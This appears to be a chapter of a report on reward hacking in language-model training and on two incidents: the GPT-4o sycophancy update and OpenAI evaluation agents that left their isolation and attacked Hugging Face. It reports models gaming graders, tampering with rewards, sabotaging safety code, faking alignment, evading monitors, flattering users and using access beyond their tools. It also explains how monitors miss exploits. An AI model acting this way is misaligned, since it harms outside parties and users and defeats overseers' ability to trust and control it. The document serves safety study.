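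Reasoning can also become less informative for other reasons. OpenAI acknowledged a loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. In the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, OpenAI stressed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought. It also reported that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic tests. These tests are good evidence for the situations they covered. A drop in the misconduct that a monitor finds in the reasoning would be weaker evidence, because the monitor can now detect less of the misconduct that occurs.

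### The search changes the system it tests

Lee and colleagues' search for near-collisions did not change ACAS X, the system they were testing. When a reasoning model is trained, the policy that finds the flaw is the model itself, and finding the flaw changes it.

A simplified version of the training rule shows how. If θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, then after each attempt

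new θ = old θ + η × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes this attempt more likely)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task earn 0.2 on average, and an exploit earns 1. The exploit moves θ by 0.8η towards repeating it. The model uses the same θ for every other task, so the change may affect its behaviour far from the environment that contained the flaw.

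The formula doesn't determine what the model learns from the exploit. The model could learn something narrow, like which folder contains the answers, or something broad, like working out what the grader rewards. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 on conflicts between human instructions and the grader. They found that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

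Anthropic saw a milder case in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from other training environments that did have one. The model also piled on disclaimers, which kept earning it a reward meant to encourage honesty.

Repairs alone would have left the model with these habits, so Anthropic went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of θ) from three days earlier, before the model had learned the behaviour. It changed the environments and resumed training. Rolling back discards at least the training done since the exploit took hold, so developers lose little training only if they notice the exploit quickly. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the tendency to reward hack until late in training.

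### Misconduct beyond the coding tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on how far the effects of reward hacking can spread, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes the design:

1. The researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early so that the task appeared to have succeeded.
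2. They trained it with RL on real programming tasks from earlier Claude training runs, choosing tasks that had at least one such weakness.
3. They tested it for other misconduct, including deception, cooperation with imaginary cyberattackers and evasion of monitoring.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended. At the same point in training, its scores for the other kinds of misconduct also rose, although nobody had trained it in any of these. In one test, the model worked on the code of a safety research project, and in 12 percent of trials it sabotaged the code in ways that could make reward hacking and other misconduct harder to detect. In half of its responses to simple questions such as "What are your goals?", its reasoning suggested that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

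The researchers told the model about the exploits in advance, selected tasks where the exploits worked, and designed the tests to provoke extreme behaviour. The experiment shows that reward hacking can have such effects under those conditions, but these rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary training.

The change was also hard to undo. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers tried to correct the model with RLHF. It then behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the correction had worked.

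A change to the training instructions was more effective. Strict warnings against reward hacking made the model far more likely to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model that hacking was allowed, which researchers call inoculation prompting, sharply reduced other misconduct, although the model still hacked. The proposed explanation is that a model which cheats with permission doesn't connect cheating with deception or sabotage. A model rewarded for cheating after a warning is also rewarded for disobedience.

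Inoculation prompting lets developers use the search to expose flaws with less damage to the model. It doesn't repair the environment, and a model trained this way may still submit work that fails its purpose. Anthropic already uses the technique, according to The Decoder. But Rogero notes that nobody understands well why it works, that later research has shown gaps in it, and that the researchers recommend it only alongside other measures.

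### Training on 80 environments known to be flawed

In August 2026, Anthropic repeated the idea with a larger model and flaws from its own training. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026) used 80 production environments known to be hackable. Models had exploited some of them in real training runs, and quality reviews had identified the rest. The team considered this a plausible stand-in for training by a developer who had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

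The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus and put it through simulated cybersecurity tests in which another language model supplied the results of every action. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus was told that it had access to the real internet but that no outside system was a legitimate target. It described an outside company's infrastructure as real, then attacked it anyway. In another, it read notes from a previous agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus then attacked the site to get the answer key.

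In other tests, the model tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Its chain of thought showed a strong desire for a high score. But when a test had no clear grader and misconduct would earn no reward, the model appeared to behave as its developers wanted. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

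The starting checkpoint never made unauthorized attacks in these simulations, but that comparison alone can't separate the effect of reward hacking from that of more training. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on several of its public models, which had received full training on better-maintained environments, and none misbehaved to the same degree. This supports the company's view that hacking was the cause, although the public models may differ from Hacker-Opus in other ways.

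Anthropic suspects that imperfect environments contributed to the real incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to computer systems, but doesn't consider them the only cause. Qi and colleagues likewise call reward hacking "a plausible risk factor" behind recent incidents.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the 2025 experiment and reproduced only part of this pattern. The team used openly available tools and models because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training methods or Claude's weights. Its write-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports a weaker or less consistent effect.

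In July 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both learned to hack and kept hacking in new environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. But neither model developed the severe misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported.

Together, these experiments give fairly strong evidence that reward hacking learned in some environments can carry over to others. Whether it also leads to sabotage or deception seems to depend on the model and the training. MacDiarmid's model sabotaged safety research, while Hacker-Opus showed no sign of doing so. This may be partly because MacDiarmid's team supplied documents about cheating at the start. A direct test would train the same model on the same flawed tasks with and without those documents.

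### Repairs that fell behind

Anthropic had been looking for flawed environments since Claude Sonnet 3.7. It started with a few automated classifiers and later reviewed every environment automatically, both before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could check them. A person had to judge each flag, and new problems appeared faster than staff could fix them.

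In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that ran them, required rewards and environments to conform to an agreed specification, and made every repaired environment pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use, some because they allowed reward hacking and others because they were broken or misconfigured.

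Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real flaws as false alarms, even though the search had exposed them and monitors had flagged them. The affected environments stayed in training longer than they should have, and training continued to reward the exploits. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms has some reason to doubt the next flag. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing one.

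Anthropic also knows that its monitors miss some flawed environments, but it can't tell from the flags how many. Its first scan in a later search for real-world incidents also missed a set of transcripts from models with internet access, which included a further incident from January 2026. After discovering the gap, Anthropic extended the search to about 481 million transcripts.

### Planted flaws supply the missing denominator

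In a test with planted flaws, developers can record every use of each flaw, so they can count all exploits as well as those a monitor caught.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built such a test from a collection of text games. They gave each agent a simulated file system containing harmless files and at least one planted opportunity to cheat. In single-player games, this was a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, an agent could read its opponent's instructions or edit a file that fed text to the opponent. For each flaw, a fixed rule h looks at the agent's situation and its action:

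h(situation, action) = 1 if the action uses the planted flaw, and 0 otherwise

Opening the hidden solution counts as a hack, so nobody has to interpret why the agent did it. The count may therefore include some innocent behaviour, such as an agent only looking around, and it leaves out exploits that the designers did not plant.

Roth and colleagues used the environments to compare models. Developers could use them to test a monitor as well. Suppose the rules record 50 hacks and the monitor flags 40 of them. Its detection rate, r, is then 80 percent. If it also flags 1 percent of the attempts without a hack, its false-alarm rate, f, is 0.01. The share of attempts it flags in total is

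flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true share of attempts with a hack. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

If the monitor flags 3 percent of ordinary rollouts, p is 0.02 / 0.79, or about 2.5 percent. But this assumes that the monitor detects natural exploits as reliably as planted ones. If it catches only 20 percent of natural exploits, p is 0.02 / 0.19, or about 10.5 percent. Wen's probe worked almost perfectly on planted behaviour and hardly at all on behaviour that nobody had planted, which suggests that the difference can be large. Planting flaws that resemble exploits from real training runs would make the estimate more believable, though the estimate still wouldn't cover kinds of exploit that nobody has seen.

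The results for 12 models also show why one planted flaw is not enough. The table gives the share of trajectories (three consecutive games each) in which selected models hacked at least once.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Reading opponent's instructions | Editing opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
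| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

Of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to exploit a bug in the game and the most likely to edit its opponent's input. A developer who had tested only one of these flaws would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The figures are rough because each model played only five trajectories per game. The bug was tested in five games, so each model's rate is based on about 25 trajectories, and one more hack would raise it by 4 percentage points.

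In further tests on five of the models, Roth and colleagues made three of the games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models hacked more as the difficulty increased. Instructions that forbade hacking reduced it in every model but did not eliminate it. Such instructions may help with a finished model, even though a similar warning during training made MacDiarmid's model worse, because a finished model gets no reward for disobeying. But they do not always help. In a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80 percent of attempts with the original instructions, 80 percent when told not to cheat, and 95 percent when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

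The researchers also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier ones. Several games often passed before a model first hacked, so a test that ends after one game can miss a model that would have started hacking in the fifth. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that a model that has found the solution file can go straight to it in the next game.

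### What a low measured rate can mean

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes reward hacking rates for newly released models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks and averages the result over 25 scenarios. By November 2026 it had tested 20 models. The range was very wide, according to the company's page and a report by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg:

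| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large differences probably mean that some models cheat much less than others on these tasks. Google's two models have rates of 8.0 and 62.8 percent, so knowing the developer isn't enough to predict the rate. Knowing a model's capability isn't enough either. Rogero found that studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more often, and that some of the studies reporting this trend also found exceptions for one developer's models.

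An average cheating rate can hide where the cheating happens. Across 25 scenarios, a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs in every scenario has the same average as one that cheats in 20 percent of runs in a single scenario and never in the others (20 / 25 = 0.8). A user who relied on the second model for that one kind of task would see cheating 25 times as often as the average suggests.

The tasks may also have been too easy to elicit hacking. Rogero points to Thaman's finding that models which don't hack on standard tasks may start when the tasks get harder, and Roth and colleagues saw the same tendency in their games. A low hacking rate may therefore rise when users give the model longer, harder or impossible tasks.

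Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests without a clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that the model was misaligned. A test can show a low rate of misbehaviour because it lacks the conditions under which misbehaviour occurs. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Finally, the measured rate counts only the cheating that the test detects. If two models both cheat in 8 percent of runs, but the test detects 90 percent of one model's exploits and 10 percent of the other's, their measured rates will be 7.2 and 0.8 percent. There is no evidence that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's result, and Gray Swan's scenarios may well detect nearly all the cheating they were designed to provoke. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check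 how much cheating the test detects. Alongside each model's score, Gray Swan could report what share of planted exploits the test detects, including exploits by models whose chain of thought reveals little.

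## Flaws exposed only in contact with users and outside systems

Even with tests such as Gray Swan's, some flaws appear only when a system interacts with people or computers that its developer doesn't control. By then, they may already have harmed someone else. Two well-documented cases come from OpenAI. In April 2025, an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems.

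### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. Developers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one new version and evaluated it. Training ended with RL on several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. The weight of each signal shaped the model's behavior.

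The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model remembered users and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on signals that favour agreeable answers, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the share of the weight on the agreeable signals, the rewards are

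honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. If w starts at 0, two changes that each add 0.25 pass their separate tests, but together they raise w to 0.5, and training starts to favour flattery. Developers can discover this only by testing the combined model for flattery.

### Good results before the launch

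The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, explicitly discourages sycophancy, which means excessive flattery or agreement. Staff had also been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But OpenAI had no test that tracked it when deciding whether to launch.

OpenAI's existing tests, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had just begun to reward them in training. They would rise whether the model had become more helpful or only more agreeable.

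A small trial is also unlikely to include the rare conversations in which flattery does the most harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 tells ChatGPT about a dangerous plan in a given week. A one-week trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90 percent chance of including no such user. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so about 5,000 of them would do so each week.

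OpenAI has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so readers can't tell how much weight the warning deserved at the time.

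### Why each answer can look fine

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about 20 plans over several weeks, and each plan is a close call that a sensible adviser might approve or advise against. A balanced model approves 70 percent of such plans and a flattering one approves 95 percent. Anyone who reads a single approval will find it reasonable. It is also very weak evidence of flattery, because it is only 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, times as likely to come from the flattering model. Twenty approvals in a row are much stronger evidence:

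(0.95 / 0.70)²⁰ ≈ 450

The flaw is in how often the model approves, which a rating of one reply can't measure. Wen's judges accepted wrong answers that a more careful reader could have caught. In this example, though, a careful reader could inspect all 20 replies separately and find nothing to correct. To detect the flaw, developers would have to give the old and new models the same borderline cases and compare how often each one approved.

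Users also rate responses before they see the consequences. A user may be grateful today for encouragement to make a decision and regret that decision months later, but nobody goes back to change the rating. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Some answers were plainly bad on their own, which makes a flaw much easier to notice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. A milder preference for agreement might have produced few such answers and lasted much longer.

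Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators so that answers look better without being better. By that description, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking in which users are the graders.

### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained about the flattery. OpenAI monitored their feedback, early usage and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flawed version was in use for up to five days.

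The rollback replaced the model but did not fix how OpenAI trained and tested it. To address that, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. A sycophancy test catches a recurrence of this flaw, but taking testers' unease seriously could also catch flaws that nobody has written a test for.

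Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first account rather thin but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down. The comparison fits the speed of OpenAI's response, but OpenAI had no broken component to report, since every change had passed its own test.

### Evaluation agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during an evaluation of the agents' ability to exploit software weaknesses. The attack harmed a company that had no part in the test, whereas the people GPT-4o flattered had at least chosen to use ChatGPT.

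The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do at their best, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other.

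On 8 July, agents got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of an improvised message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

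Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents gained access to production systems, credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets the company hosts.

### A search for the rules of the scorer

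Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks without doing the task. They kept working because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. The paper describes a further check on whether an agent obtained the flag by exploiting the intended weakness, and the agents concluded that a flag obtained any other way would fail.

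OpenAI had not implemented this check. Its scorer would have accepted the flags, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 of the 100 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully and noted that the two motives were often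 hard to separate.

OpenAI's summary focuses more on agents looking for solutions online. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but the fixes differ. Keeping the solutions secret would help against agents that try to copy them, but it would do little against agents that already have an answer and are checking whether it will be accepted.

The CoastRunners agent was trained on its game's real score, so it didn't have to guess how points were awarded. The agents in ExploitGym relied on a published description of a scorer that differed from the one OpenAI used. Their behaviour therefore revealed little about OpenAI's scorer and much more about what training had taught them to do when stuck. OpenAI's scorer did have a flaw, because it would have wrongly passed any agent that submitted its shortcut flag. If all the agents had done so, there might have been no attack, and OpenAI might have overestimated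 its models' skill.

### What the evaluation had assumed wrongly

In Jackson's terms, E included the assumptions that the agents could not reach each other or the outside world, that an agent could solve each task in the intended way, and that an agent unable to do so would eventually give up.

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Wijk and colleagues explain that some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. ExploitGym's makers did not intend this, and it is often difficult to tell whether an unsolved task is impossible or just very hard.

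These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

The broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified mostly made models lose points they deserved. In ExploitGym, agents with much more time and skill responded to broken tasks by looking for another way to pass. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

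They had probably learned some of this in training. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent went beyond the tools it was meant to use, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on.

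So the optimizer had exposed flaws in the training environments before the attack, and the rollouts contained the evidence. OpenAI recognized the pattern only when it looked for it after the attack.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's two accounts describe several earlier occasions on which staff saw part of the problem:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
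| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert trace unusual activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume on a rebuilt service |
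| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They treated the outage as a security problem, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the evaluations. The agents found another route in about a day. The Avalon-M1 team had seen the same kind of displacement when it blocked one source of answers at a time.

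OpenAI discovered partly by luck that it was responsible for the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

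The agents had written openly about the attack in their chain of thought, but OpenAI's monitors were not running on this evaluation. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this one.

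There is little independent evidence about the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official start as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the agents' training and the quality of OpenAI's response, so they could not check the company's explanation of why nobody acted sooner.

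Developers take even longer to learn of some exposures. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least a month later.

### The repairs and the pause in training

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused RL training on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, it was still holding off on its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

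The lasting changes cover the isolation of agents, the detection of misconduct and what training rewards:

- OpenAI is putting high-risk agents in more isolated environments behind several independent barriers, so that one failure should not give them a way out.
- It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
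- It is setting clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.
- It is expanding the use of graders that reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The last change addresses the cause most directly, because an agent that can earn reward by reporting a broken task has less reason to look for a way around it. But the reward is hard to set. Suppose stopping always earned 0.3 and solving a task earned 1. An agent with a 20 percent chance of solving the task would average 0.2 by trying, so it would earn more by giving up. Training would then produce agents that called difficult tasks broken. To prevent this, the grading has to depend on which tasks really are broken, and OpenAI may not know that for tasks like the 198 in ExploitGym.

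In early work, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers' versions use. Because the test closely resembles the incident that prompted it, it provides less evidence about how the model would behave when stuck on some other kind of task.

### Who noticed, and who bore the cost

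| | GPT-4o update | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known warning | Some expert testers, before launch | An OpenAI team, about six weeks before the attack |
| Who noticed the harm | Users and OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Time until OpenAI understood the problem | About three days after the release began | Nine days after the attack began |
| How the harm stopped | OpenAI restored the old model | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
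| Who bore the cost | Users who received bad advice | Hugging Face, and later OpenAI through delays |

OpenAI reacted faster to the flattery largely because hundreds of millions of people were using the model and could complain to the company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring but had no way to know whom to complain to. When it disclosed the attack, it still did not know which model was responsible.

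In both cases, people inside OpenAI had noticed something before outsiders were harmed. The GPT-4o testers had a vague impression, while the team in the Hugging Face case had seen agents break specific rules in May. More sensitive tests might have helped with GPT-4o, but the Hugging Face case depended more on whether the warning reached someone with the authority to stop the evaluations.

When a flaw shows up during training, the developer usually loses some computing time and has to make a repair. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and keep staff working around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The harm from the GPT-4o update is harder to establish. Someone who made a bad decision after ChatGPT encouraged it may never connect the two, and OpenAI's accounts of the update include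 no estimate of how many people were harmed.

When outsiders bear part of the cost of an incident, a developer has too little reason to look for flaws early. Suppose a $1 million check would prevent an incident with a 5 percent chance of happening. The incident would cost the developer $10 million and other people $30 million. The developer's expected loss is $0.5 million, so the check does not pay for itself. But the combined expected loss is $2 million, twice the price of the check.

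The Hugging Face incident had considerable consequences for OpenAI, including the pause and what it called significant delays to its research. These give OpenAI and its competitors a stronger reason to invest in prevention. But a developer faces such consequences only if someone traces the harm back to it. Hugging Face's records contained the address of an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face might eventually have made the connection, but the two companies' evidence came together because OpenAI investigated its own alert.
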